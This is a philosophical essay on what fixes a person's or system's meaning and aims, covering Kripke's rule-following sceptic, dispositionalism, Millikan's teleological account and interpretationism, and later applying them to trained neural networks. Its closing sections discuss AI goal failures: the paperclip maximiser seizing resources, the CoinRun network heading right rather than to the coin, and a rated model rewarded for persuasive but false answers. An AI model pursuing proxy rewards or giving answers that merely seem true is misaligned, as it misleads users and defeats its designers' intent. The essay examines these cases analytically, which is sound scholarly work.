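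In *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, Guardo argues that we know what we mean without inference. In his example, he says that analytic philosophers respect Schelling's work, which surprises a listener who is thinking of the German idealist. Guardo meant the American economist Thomas Schelling, and he knows this without working it out from evidence about his own behaviour. But he has no such knowledge of his dispositions, especially those that have never shown themselves. Suppose Jones knows without inference that she means addition. If meaning addition consisted in being disposed to give countless answers that she has never given, she would have to know about all those dispositions without inference too. She doesn't, so Guardo concludes that meaning addition isn't a matter of having them.

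This version of the argument holds even if the anti-normativists are entirely right. Guardo notes that it would still work if what Jones means justified her answer only on the condition that she wants to speak the truth, and that it hardly needs the notion of justification. The argument also applies to intentions. The detective has to infer from the evidence that the shopper intends to buy butter, but the shopper usually knows this without observing his own behavior.

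The weakest step is the inference from knowing what one means to knowing one's dispositions. Water is H₂O, but a child can see that there is water in a glass without being able to see that there is H₂O in it. Similarly, Jones might know that she means addition without knowing that this consists in having certain dispositions. Guardo's 2014 version includes a further premise that blocks this reply. It holds that a dispositionalist who wants to answer Kripke must analyse the *concept* of meaning and can't just report a discovery about what meaning turns out to be. Dispositionalists who reject that premise avoid the argument, but they still have to explain how people come to know so easily what they mean. The argument also doesn't apply to an animal or a machine that has aims but no knowledge of them.

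Both sides accept that aims bring standards of correctness, but they dispute whether these standards are oughts. The poisoner example makes it very hard to believe that an intention by itself gives anyone a reason to carry it out. That leaves normativists to defend a requirement of coherence, or the claim that norms define what an intention is. If they fail, dispositionalists no longer have to derive an ought from facts about what people would do, but they still have to explain why butter meets the standard and margarine doesn't.

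## If aims are normative, can natural facts still fix them?

Even if the normativists are right that anyone who intends to add ought to give certain answers, it doesn't follow that dispositions can't fix what a person intends. Many philosophers think that natural facts (descriptive facts of the kind the sciences study) could fix even a normative aim.

### The missing premise

Written out, the argument is:

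1. The fact that Jones intends to add is normative, because it consists at least partly in what she ought to answer.
2. Facts about what Jones would answer are descriptive.
3. Therefore, facts about what Jones would answer do not fix whether she intends to add.

Premise 1 needs more than an ought that follows from what Jones intends. As Hattiangadi says in a passage quoted in *The Normativity of Meaning*, a theory of rain doesn't have to account for the fact that people ought to carry umbrellas.

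Even if we grant premise 1, the conclusion follows only if descriptive facts never fix normative ones, and most moral philosophers think that descriptive facts do fix normative ones. Suppose two men poison their business partners, and the cases are exactly alike in motive, suffering and every other descriptive respect. If one man did wrong, so did the other. Wrongness *supervenes* on the descriptive facts, which means that two acts can't differ in wrongness unless they also differ in those facts. Even Moore thought that two things with exactly the same intrinsic nature must be equally good.

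This shows that calling a fact normative doesn't rule out a descriptive basis for it, but not that dispositions are the descriptive facts that fix aims. The wrongness of a poisoning depends partly on what happens to the victim, and what Jones intends might similarly depend on her past or on the people around her.

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, lists four claims that a dispositionalist might make, from strongest to weakest:

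- "Jones means addition by '+'" is synonymous with some statement about her dispositions.
- Meaning addition is the same property as having certain dispositions, and we can know this *a priori*, without relying on evidence.
- It is the same property, but we could only discover this from evidence.
- Meaning merely supervenes on dispositions.

Boghossian thinks that Kripke mostly had claims of the first two kinds in mind. If meaning is normative, this shows at most that the *concept* of meaning isn't the concept of a disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that leading to the greatest happiness makes an act good, while denying that "good" means this.

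### Water and H₂O

In 1997 Scott Soames, an American philosopher of language, argued that Kripke's sceptic relies on an ambiguity in the word "determine". Soames summarized the sceptic's case roughly as follows:

1. If Jones meant addition by "+", then either non-intentional facts determined this or it was a primitive fact.
2. Non-intentional facts did not determine it.
3. It was not a primitive fact.
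4. Therefore, it was never a fact that Jones meant addition.

Non-intentional facts are those we can state without assuming what anyone means, believes or wants, such as facts about Jones's past answers and her dispositions. As Pinto explains in *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism* (2001), Soames distinguishes two ways such facts might determine what she means. They determine it a priori if someone who knew them could deduce what she means without further evidence, and metaphysically if they could not hold without her meaning what she does.

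Water illustrates the difference. *Reply to Critics* (2023) describes "water is H₂O" as necessary if true, even though we can know it only from evidence. Someone who knew where every H₂O molecule in a glass was, but had never learned that water consists of such molecules, couldn't deduce that the glass contained water. But nothing besides the molecules is needed to make it water, so no glass could contain them without containing water. Kripke had made this kind of necessity famous in lectures he gave in 1970, so Soames was using one of Kripke's own distinctions against Kripke's sceptic.

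If "determine" means a priori determination, Soames accepts premise 2, because someone could know all of Jones's dispositions without being able to deduce that she ought to answer 125. But then premise 3 has no support, because a "primitive" fact is now just one we can't deduce from non-intentional facts, and facts about water are primitive in that sense too. If "determine" means metaphysical determination, premise 3 is plausible, but Kripke hasn't established premise 2. Soames thinks it is false, because he is convinced that two people alike in all the relevant non-intentional respects would have to mean the same thing.

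This is a good reply to the claim that Kripke *proved* there are no facts about meaning, but it is less satisfying as an answer to his question. Chemists identified the molecules and showed how they account for the way water behaves, whereas Soames gives us reason to expect that some combination of facts fixes what Jones means without telling us which. His reply therefore doesn't help us decide what the man who forgets to carry means. Pinto stresses that Kripke also asked how Jones is justified in answering 125. If she couldn't deduce the answer from the fact that fixes what she means, that fact may not explain her justification.

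The distinction helps us think about animals and machines that can't tell us their aims. Even if we couldn't deduce a fish's aims from a complete record of its dispositions, the dispositions might still fix those aims, and we could look for evidence of the aims in the usual ways.

Boghossian has two arguments against the third claim on his list, that meaning addition turns out to *be* having certain dispositions. Suppose Jones reads "68 + 57" and is disposed to say "125", but keeps quiet. Her meaning addition helps explain why she has this disposition. If meaning addition simply were the disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself, and nothing can explain itself. The water example doesn't help here, because if we can explain something by saying that a substance is water, we should also be able to explain it by saying that the substance is H₂O.

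A dispositionalist could reply that general dispositions can explain particular ones. An investor's caution explains why she is disposed to turn down a particular offer, and Jones's disposition to give sums might likewise explain her disposition to say "125". This seems right if something unifies the general disposition. If it is only a long list of particular dispositions that includes this one, citing the list doesn't explain why she has this one.

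The second argument is that different creatures may add best in different conditions. Humans do best when they are rested and it is quiet. Boghossian imagines that Jabba the Hutt, the slug-like alien from *Star Wars*, might add best when he is short of sleep and surrounded by noise. If meaning addition were the same property as being disposed to give sums in conditions that suit humans, Jabba couldn't mean addition, however good he was at it. We could tailor the conditions to each creature, but then there would be no single disposition that all adders share.

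Neither argument counts against supervenience. Jones and Jabba could both mean addition even if different dispositions make this true of each, just as a gear and an electrical pulse can both carry a one.

### Questions that stay open

Bilgrami tries to rule out the third claim in a different way, with Moore's question, which stays open however much we know about a person's dispositions. The usual reply is that someone in 1800 could know what water was and still sensibly ask whether it consisted of hydrogen and oxygen. Her question was open because she had two concepts, so its being open was no evidence of two substances.

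Bilgrami anticipates this reply in the second half of his pincer argument. The person in 1800 picked out water by one of its other natural properties, such as being the clear liquid that falls as rain. But Bilgrami thinks that the word for a commitment must convey something that isn't natural.

This assumes that anything a word conveys beyond the state it refers to must be another property of that state. But it might instead reflect how the speaker is thinking. When a fan shouts "Hurrah!" at a goal, we learn something we wouldn't learn from "the ball crossed the line", but it isn't another property of the goal.

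### Gibbard's plans

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard developed this idea in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012). On his view, to say what Jones means by "+" is to say how she ought to use it, and to say how someone ought to act is to express a plan. A teacher who says that Jones means addition is, roughly, expressing a plan to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 if in Jones's position.

This explains why Moore's question stays open. However much the teacher knows about what Jones would do, she still has to decide what to do in Jones's position. Bilgrami would then have noticed the teacher's plan, which isn't a property of Jones. The property that Jones has when she means addition can be entirely natural. Gibbard can therefore accept that claims about meaning are normative and still hold that natural facts can fix what people mean.

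In 2018 Hattiangadi objected that this explanation is circular. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she distinguishes "straight" explanations of a claim, which say what would make it true, from "oblique" ones, which describe the state of mind of someone who makes it. We can explain "stealing is wrong" obliquely only if we have a straight explanation of what it is for a state of mind to be about stealing. Gibbard wants to explain that kind of fact obliquely too, in terms of plans, but plans are also about things.

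The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a man called Glenn who says, "Let's write a fugue!" We take him to be planning to write one. But his finite history also fits a plan to write a fugue if it is before a certain date and a novel if it is later. An account of meaning that relies on plans needs something that makes the first plan the one he has.

Gibbard replied by comparing the case to hedonism. Suppose ethical hedonists are right that being good consists in being pleasurable. Then the property of being good has a straight, naturalistic explanation, but the hedonists' claim is still an ethical one. If the British philosopher A. J. Ayer was right about ethical language, the claim amounts to a cheer for everything pleasurable and for nothing else. Similarly, having a plan to write a fugue could consist in some natural property of Glenn's, but the claim that it does would be normative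 and would itself express a plan.

This answers the charge that Gibbard both denies and presupposes facts about what plans are about, since he doesn't have to deny them. But the hedonist names a property, pleasure, whereas Gibbard's comparison allows for a corresponding property without identifying it. To find one that distinguishes planning a fugue from planning a fugue-then-novel, he would have to solve the problems that dispositionalists face. To someone who doesn't yet understand planning, his reply would also be less informative than the hedonist's, because it explains claims about plans by saying that they express plans.

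Gibbard's view doesn't require a system to be able to express its own aims. If a dog is digging under a fence, we can make plans for what to do in its position and so say that it is trying to get out. Oddly, though, two people could agree about everything the dog would ever do and still disagree about what it is trying to do, because they plan differently for its position. No further fact about the dog would show that either of them was missing something. For a pocket calculator, it is hard to know what such planning would involve.

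### Taking aims as basic

Other philosophers agree with Kripke that no natural facts explain what a person intends, but don't see this as a threat. Colin McGinn objected in 1984 that the sceptic assumes without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who rejects this assumption can still accept supervenience. They could hold that exact duplicates always have the same aims, but deny that we can explain aims in more basic terms.

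The philosopher John McDowell thinks the sceptic's puzzle depends on a mistaken picture of the mind. The sceptic treats whatever Jones has in mind as if it were a written sign, which means nothing until someone interprets it. The word "butter" on a shopping list could be a code for margarine, but a shopper who intends to buy butter doesn't have to work out what his intention is about. If intentions don't need interpreting, the sceptic can't cast doubt on what they are about by proposing deviant interpretations.

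This is a persuasive account of what it is like to have an intention. But even if we drop all talk of interpretation, we can still ask what makes butter, and not margarine, accord with the man's intention. McDowell would say the question seems urgent only to someone who still has the mistaken picture. That may be true of someone who insists on an answer in natural terms, but one can ask the question without insisting on that.

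Boghossian argued in 2012 that people who take meaning as basic also have trouble explaining how a rule guides anyone. If the shopper has to infer from his intention that he should pick up this tub, and inferring is itself following a rule, he will need another inference to apply that rule, and so on without end. Alexander Miller, drawing on McDowell, replies that no inference is needed, because someone trained in a practice of following rules of a certain kind applies them immediately. Miller adds that we can't explain this training or practice without mentioning meaning.

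These accounts apply most naturally to people. Spiders aren't trained in a custom of following rules, so such training can't be what gives a spider the aim of catching flies. Verheggen also rejects reduction, and her account excludes more systems. She argues that having thoughts requires being aware that one could be mistaken, and that one can gain this awareness only by using language with another person to talk about a shared world. It seems to follow that a system without language has no intentions. Someone who says only that aims are basic can accept that the spider has one, but can then say little about why a thermostat doesn't have one too.

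### Judging what one intends

Wright doesn't want to give up on explanation so early. He thinks an account of intention should explain how people can know what they intend without inference, even though intending has no distinctive feel. Intention also resembles a disposition in one respect, because what a person does in situations she hasn't yet considered can count for or against her having the intention.

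He proposes that a person's best judgement about what she intends helps to determine what she intends, rather than just reporting an intention that was already settled. A best judgement is one she makes in good conditions, such as when she is paying attention and isn't deceiving herself. Similarly, a referee's decision about whether to allow a goal helps to determine whether the goal stands, although the decision can be overturned if the referee was bribed.

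This handles several earlier cases well. The shopper judges that he is trying to buy butter, so buying margarine is a mistake even if he does it every week. The man who forgets to carry judges that he is adding, so 28 is the wrong answer for 19 + 19 even if nobody can persuade him of it. Neither verdict requires us to pick out the right dispositions.

But it depends on what the judgements are about. The man judges that he is *adding*, and the sceptic will ask what makes this a judgement about addition rather than about some function that fits his mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wright takes judgement as primitive. His account therefore explains how people who can already make judgements come to have determinate intentions, but it doesn't explain the judgements themselves.

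As far as anyone knows, dogs make no judgements about their intentions, so Wright's proposal can't explain why a dog is after a rabbit and not the rabbit's shadow. A machine that printed "I am adding" would also have to judge that it was adding, and we would need a separate account of what that judging involves. A dog that could make such judgements would be a very different animal, so asking what it would judge may not tell us what an actual dog is after.

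### Two people alike in every natural respect

Boghossian goes further than anyone so far by also arguing against supervenience. His argument relies on the finitude problem rather than on normativity, and he isn't sure that meaning is normative.

Jones has no disposition to answer the enormous sums over which addition and skaddition differ. (This assumes, with Boghossian and against Blackburn, that what she would say with a vastly bigger brain doesn't count.) So nothing in her dispositions makes addition rather than skaddition the standard for those sums. Boghossian concludes that either what people mean is indeterminate or something besides natural facts fixes it, and he leaves us to choose.

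The second option has a strange consequence. If Jones determinately means addition and this doesn't supervene on natural facts, she could have a duplicate, with the same history and every atom in the same place, who means skaddition. The two would do the same sums, make the same slips and give the same answers all their lives.

One could object that Boghossian's argument tacitly demands an explanation. Perhaps Jones's dispositions do determine that she means addition, and nobody can explain how because explanations have to stop somewhere. Boghossian accepts that they stop somewhere, but thinks we can sometimes just see that a claim of this sort is wrong. His example is the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that the word "bald" has a sharp boundary, so that losing one particular hair makes a man bald. It is hard to believe that the way people use the word could determine an exact number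 of hairs. But Williamson does believe it, so the example won't persuade everyone.

Lewis's appeal to naturalness is a more promising way out. Lewis thought that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding is doing something different. If that is right, it is presumably right in every possible situation, so it can't distinguish Jones from her duplicate. Both would mean addition, and supervenience would survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to properties that figure in laws of nature and to mathematical functions. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't prove that no such notion exists.

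Boghossian thinks indeterminacy is easier to deal with for a device. He takes from Stabler the example of a plain wire that burns out after passing on 57 electrical pulses. As with Kripke's multiplying machine, the wire might have failed or might have done exactly what it was for, and the designer's intentions help to settle which. The wire's aim, if we want to call it that, comes from the designer.

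Jones can't get her aims from a further intention of her own, because we would then have to ask what fixes that intention. A dog has no designer to give it aims either. But we can easily accept that there is no fact about whether a dog chasing rabbits is after rabbits or rabbits-within-a-billion-miles. Indeterminacy is harder to accept for Jones, who can state a rule that covers every number and takes herself to mean exactly that rule.

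## Can a system's history supply its aims?

A dog has no designer, but many philosophers think that a creature's ancestry can give it aims. Their model is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and breed, whereas the noise made no difference. So pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that pumps weakly is a bad one, even if it thumps loudly.

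*Teleological* theories of content extend this idea to the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a mental state represents on these theories depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A thing's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

A thing can have a function that it hardly ever performs. Very few sperm reach an egg, but sperm have tails because the few that did reach one passed the design on. Ruth Garrett Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that human intentions rest on purposes of this kind. She agrees with Kripke's sceptic that any instruction Jones gives herself needs interpreting, and infers that the most basic purposes must be ones that nobody has put into words or images. She also agrees that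 dispositions can't supply these purposes, but thinks that evolution does.

### The hoverfly's rule

Male hoverflies spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. The biologists Collett and Land found that a male doesn't turn towards a female and follow her. He flies in a straight line to intercept her, and chooses his direction by this rule:

turn = a − v/10 ± 180°

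Here a is the angle of her image from the centre of his retina, and v is the image's speed across it in degrees per second. If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, then 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he should turn through 130° (the minus sign gives the direction). The rule works because females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed. A male first notices one at roughly 0.7 metres, and he always accelerates at the same rate, so the movement of her image, which is the only information he has, is enough to determine his turn.

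Millikan then constructs a rival rule modeled on quus. Suppose that, by chance, no female had ever flown past at an angle that made her image move clockwise at 500 to 510 degrees per second. A male following the *quoverfly rule* stays put when the image moves in that range and makes the usual turn otherwise. This rule fits every successful chase in the history of the species.

Millikan replies that a rule can fit the successes without explaining them. A red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the lining, and mentioning that the coat is red doesn't improve the explanation. Similarly, the exception for speeds between 500 and 510 never helped any male find a mate. We can drop it and explain equally well why hoverflies have this mechanism.

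She then changes the example so that the flies' dispositions fit the rival rule too. Every healthy male now has a blind spot at those speeds and never reacts. On a simple dispositional account, he follows the quoverfly rule perfectly, but on Millikan's account he fails to follow the hoverfly rule, because staying put never helped an ancestor to breed. So a whole species could make the same systematic error, a kind of case dispositionalists found hard to allow. If a gust of wind turns a male in the right direction, he matches the hoverfly rule only by accident.

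However, no ancestor ever bred by turning correctly at those speeds either. To extend the rule to them, Millikan has to assume that the hoverfly rule is objectively the simpler of the two, not just simpler for us to state. She admits that she is taking for granted a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. Lewis made much the same assumption about addition, and a dispositionalist who shared it could exclude skaddition without mentioning evolution. The distinctive advantage of a historical account is that it gives a reason to count some of a creature's dispositions as failures.

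### From flies to sums

Nobody inherits a rule for "+", so Millikan also needs an account of learned purposes. She uses the example of rats, which avoid anything that tastes like what they ate shortly before falling ill. Rats have this mechanism because it kept earlier rats away from poison. If a rat eats soap and falls ill, it acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before, and even if an infection, not the soap, made it ill. Such a purpose can harm the rat, as when it has learned to avoid corn and will starve unless it eats some.

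Millikan thinks people learn arithmetic through mechanisms that are much more general but work on the same principle. What Jones means by "+" depends on how evolution equipped humans to form concepts and on the lessons she had. Other people with similar brains and lessons will mean the same. This view has a plausible implication for the man who forgets to carry. If he had the same lessons as everyone else, he means addition and gets it wrong, even if he would never take back an answer.

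But Millikan leaves it to psychologists to work out what these learning mechanisms are, so she doesn't show how they would get from a finite number of lessons to addition rather than skaddition. She describes her solution as "in very rough and broad outline".

### Flies, food and small dark things

The coat's redness was easy to exclude because it did nothing to keep anyone warm. Deciding what to exclude is harder when several properties contribute to the explanation.

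A frog snaps at passing flies, and an internal state links seeing them to snapping. According to Bergman, the usual candidates for what this state indicates are a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. A pellet from a BB gun might also trigger the state, but the state doesn't seem to be about pellets. The frog's ancestors nearly always encountered the three candidates together. A frog noticed a fly because the fly was small, dark and moving, and benefited because the fly was food, so we can't leave out either fact.

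A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if it is after food, but has succeeded if it is after small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander takes the second view of toads. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, she thinks that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects because they evolved to respond to such objects. Millikan's treatment of the hoverfly suggests a view like the first. Male hoverflies dart after pebbles and distant birds as readily as after females, but only catching females ever led to offspring, so a male who chases a pebble has failed to get what he was after.

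PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes this indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories. One reply is that each trait has a single correct function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Price has developed principles for identifying it, and Enç has raised problems for them. Another possible reply is to accept that there is no fact about what the frog's state represents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* warns that we might then have to say the same about many of the unconscious states that cognitive scientists attribute to people.

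Millikan's account suggests a better reply, at least for aims. On her account, the hoverfly has two purposes, to turn by the formula and, by doing so, to catch females. The frog could likewise have the purpose of snapping at small dark things as a means of eating. When it swallows a pellet, it succeeds at the first and fails at the second, just as the shopper succeeds in buying the tub in his hand but fails to buy butter. This explains how the same snap can be both a success and a failure, though it doesn't settle what the frog's inner state represents.

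### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact physical replica of him, now known as Swampman. Suppose the lightning copies the shopper instead. The replica walks into town and picks up margarine, and he would put it back if someone showed him the label. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a historical theory he isn't after butter and hasn't made a mistake. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* presents the objection by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*: doesn't Swampman have eyes, hands and passions, and doesn't he laugh if we tickle him?

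Some philosophers accept the conclusion. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) agrees that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Swampman could presumably acquire aims as he learned, if learning can establish functions independently of evolution. This would be harder on Millikan's account, on which a rat's learning gives it purposes only because of what the same learning mechanism did for earlier rats.

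Others reply that imaginary cases can't refute a claim about what aims really are. A liquid that looks like water isn't water unless it is H₂O, and Swampman's states might likewise only resemble aims. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson deny that teleological theorists can use this reply, and Papineau and Schulte have each answered them.

The comparison with water does seem weak. We can tell the imaginary liquid from water by testing it, because being H₂O affects how water behaves. But no test of Swampman's behaviour or brain could distinguish him from the shopper. He would walk further to find butter and complain if the shop had none, and we can best predict this by supposing that he wants butter.

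The Swampman case is compatible with the claim that aims supervene on natural facts, because Swampman and the shopper have different histories, and histories are natural facts. If the historical theory is right, the case shows only that aims don't supervene on a system's present structure and dispositions.

### Purpose after Darwin

Burgess raises a more basic doubt while explaining Kripke's views. He points out that "function" can mean either an activity or a purpose. Pumping blood is the purpose of the Jarvik artificial heart, because its inventor designed it for that. But if natural hearts are products of evolution, pumping is only something they do, because nobody intended it. Animals that moved fluids around their bodies efficiently tended to leave more offspring. Burgess thinks Darwin removed purpose from biology, much as seventeenth-century scientists had removed it from physics.

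Defenders of biological functions can agree that nobody intended hearts to do anything. They claim that what earlier hearts did still explains why hearts exist, and that this gives a non-arbitrary way to distinguish hearts that work from hearts that don't. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. In 1976, Christopher Boorse described a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. It would be odd to say that the leak is *for* poisoning people, or that it malfunctions when someone in a gas mask repairs the hose.

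Nicholas Shea, whose work Butlin draws on, avoids such cases by recognizing only functions that arise from a short list of processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. These processes produce complex systems that, unlike the leak, bring about results reliably. The restriction is reasonable, but someone who shares Burgess's doubts could say that we chose which processes count.

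Even if hearts have functions, it doesn't follow that anything ought to perform its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says teleological theories treat functional "norms" as descriptive rather than prescriptive. The function of the hooks on a tapeworm's head is to grip its host's gut, but that gives nobody a reason to want them to succeed. So a biological function could supply a standard of correctness, but not a reason to act.

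### What the designer had in mind

Kripke's machine that fell from the sky had no designer, but most machines do, and the designer's intention seems to set the standard for what the machine should do, as it does for the adding machine with the missing wire. This could explain how machines get their aims from people, but not how people come to have aims.

Designers also have to convey their intentions to the machine, often by giving it a rule or a goal. Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that any rule or goal has unlimited possible interpretations, including some the designer would reject. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so adding more rules doesn't help.

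One example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser, a machine whose goal is to collect as many paperclips as possible. It might steal them or use its makers' atoms as raw material. Another is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the pitch. No rule prohibited this, but it was dangerous and made games dull, so the rules were changed.

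These examples combine two different problems. A machine that took "paperclip" to mean paperclips until 2030 and staples after that would be misinterpreting its goal, like someone who took "+" to mean quaddition. A machine that steals paperclips has interpreted its goal correctly, just as the footballers understood what a touchdown was, and has found a way to achieve it that its designer didn't think to forbid.

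The second problem may still limit what a designer's intentions can determine. Badea and Artus suggest that people perhaps didn't realize how much they valued skill in football until the flying wedge threatened it. Similarly, a designer may have no intention about a case she has never considered, and then her intentions can't determine whether the machine has handled it correctly.

### Training as selection

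Goldstein and Levinstein compare the training of a neural network to natural selection. Engineers choose a way of scoring the network's outputs, and the numerical settings, or *weights*, that improve the score tend to persist. Unlike random genetic mutation, training moves the weights towards a better score, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, since both processes create a distinction between normal and abnormal performance.

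They use the comparison to defend the view that language models represent the world, even though the first phase of training rewards a model only for predicting the next word. Some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook, so training might select for it.

Butlin agrees that training can give parts of a network functions, but he thinks it gives a whole system a *goal* only in special circumstances. He contrasts two kinds of training. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, was trained by *supervised learning*. After each answer, the training process used the correct label to adjust the network's weights. AlexNet has the function of labelling pictures, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. But its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it never does one thing in order to be able to do another.

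In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. For each action a in a situation s, DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect to follow. After each move, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of:

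R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. If a move earns nothing but leads to a situation with good prospects, this quantity tends to be positive, and the estimate for the move goes up. Over many games, credit for a reward passes back to the moves that made it possible. DQN therefore comes to make moves because of what they lead to, and Butlin thinks this gives it a goal.

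This account has an implication much like the verdict on Swampman. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy what DQN does in every situation. The two networks would have the same *policy*, the function that gives an agent's action in each state. But Butlin holds that only DQN would have a goal, because only its training depended on the results of its moves. This is hard to accept for the same reason as before. The copy would give up points now to win more later, as DQN does, and we could predict its moves by supposing it was trying to get a high score.

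Butlin also denies that language models have goals if they have only learned to predict text, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. But developers of chatbots like ChatGPT add a second phase of training, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe. People or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the model learns to produce responses that get high ratings. When this phase uses reinforcement learning, each word affects what the model writes next, and the rating depends on the whole response. Models trained this way seem to meet Butlin's conditions.

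### When two aims earn the same reward

Butlin is more concerned with which systems have goals than with which goals they have. A system's training may fit two goals equally well. In the CoinRun experiment, the coin that gave the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward.

Millikan would ask which of these explains the reward. Going right earned a reward only because the coin was there, so her account implies that training selected for reaching the coin. If the network ignores coins and simply heads right, the account still implies that it is aiming at the coin and fails whenever someone puts the coin elsewhere. We could add, as with the frog, that it has the purpose of going right as a means to the coin. It would then have both aims, but we still wouldn't know which it would pursue when they conflict,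 which is what we would most want to know.

Addition provides a harder case. Suppose two engineers each train a network on sums like 12 + 15, which need no carrying. The first engineer wants an adding machine, and her scoring program compares each answer with the sum. The second wants a cipher machine, and his program compares each answer with the result of adding without carrying. On these problems, the two results are always the same. If the networks start with the same weights and receive the same problems in the same order, they will get the same scores and adjustments and end up identical. Given 27 and 15, both might print 32, which is the answer the second engineer wants but not the first.

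If the cause of the reward determines the aim, only the first network has made a mistake. Yet the difference between the scoring programs never affected either network. Someone who accepts the historical verdict on Swampman may accept this too, since both cases involve physical duplicates with different aims. It is also natural to say that the two networks are *for* different things, because their makers wanted different things from them, but much less natural to say that they are *trying* to do different things.

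Simplicity doesn't clearly settle the matter. Addition may be the more natural function, but adding without carrying is the shorter procedure. Perhaps training gave both networks the aim of getting the right result when nothing needs carrying, but left their aim indeterminate when something does.

Human ratings create another difficulty. Suppose people approve of a model's answers when the answers seem true to them, and every answer that seems true during training is true. The designers want true answers, but the most direct cause of the reward is that the answers seem true. The model's history therefore supplies two standards, what its designers intended and what earned the reward, and if the model later gives a persuasive but false answer, it fails by the first and succeeds by the second.

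## Does the best interpretation of a system fix its aims?

Swampman has no history, but we can best predict what he does by supposing that he wants butter. *Interpretationists* think that this is enough for him to want it, because they hold that the best overall interpretation of a system fixes its aims and beliefs. On their view, a network that copied DQN's moves would also have DQN's goal, however engineers had trained it. (Davidson, who invented Swampman, was a leading interpretationist but didn't accept this verdict. He thought that people's words and thoughts get their content partly from their past dealings with the world.)

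Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of a person fixes their aims, even if nobody has produced that interpretation. An interpreter can be wrong about which interpretation is best, so seeing an aim in someone doesn't mean they have it. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of an ancient thinker who explains an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground. This is a bad explanation even if it satisfies him, so the apple has no such desire.

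### What makes an interpretation the best

In 1973 Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand speakers of a wholly unfamiliar language. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Under Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that the speakers' beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Speakers can still be mistaken about some things. Suppose a two-masted boat called a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", which is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. He may have misjudged where the mast is. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he saw the boat correctly and uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

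The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the best interpretation of a system is the one that best predicts its behaviour. A chess computer's opponent could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but will do better to ask what someone who wanted to win would play. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his claim that anything we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They add that Dennett excluded thermometers, because attributing beliefs to a thermometer explains it no better than treating it as an artefact does.

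Lederman and Mahowald propose three tests of a good explanation. Its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to work out. Saying that the apple wants to fall fails the second test, because we can't tell in advance when it will want to. Saying that a woman wants coffee does much better, because it leads us to expect that she won't want more after several cups and that she may want some again tomorrow.

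Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 by imagining that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis's interpreter can use facts about Karl's internal workings as well as his behaviour, while Davidson's has only behaviour. For Lewis, the best interpretation represents Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, given the life he has had, and as acting on those beliefs and desires. In practice, what he ought to believe and want is roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place.

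### The lost queen

Suppose a club chess player moves her queen to a square where her opponent's knight can fork it and her king, attacking both at once. When it does, she has to move her king, and the knight takes the queen. We could interpret her as wanting to win and overlooking the fork, or as foreseeing the fork and wanting to lose the queen.

Her move fits both interpretations because what people do depends on their beliefs and desires together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defined desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If the queen had been as safe as the player thought, her move might have helped her win. So she can be trying to win even though the move ruins her chances.

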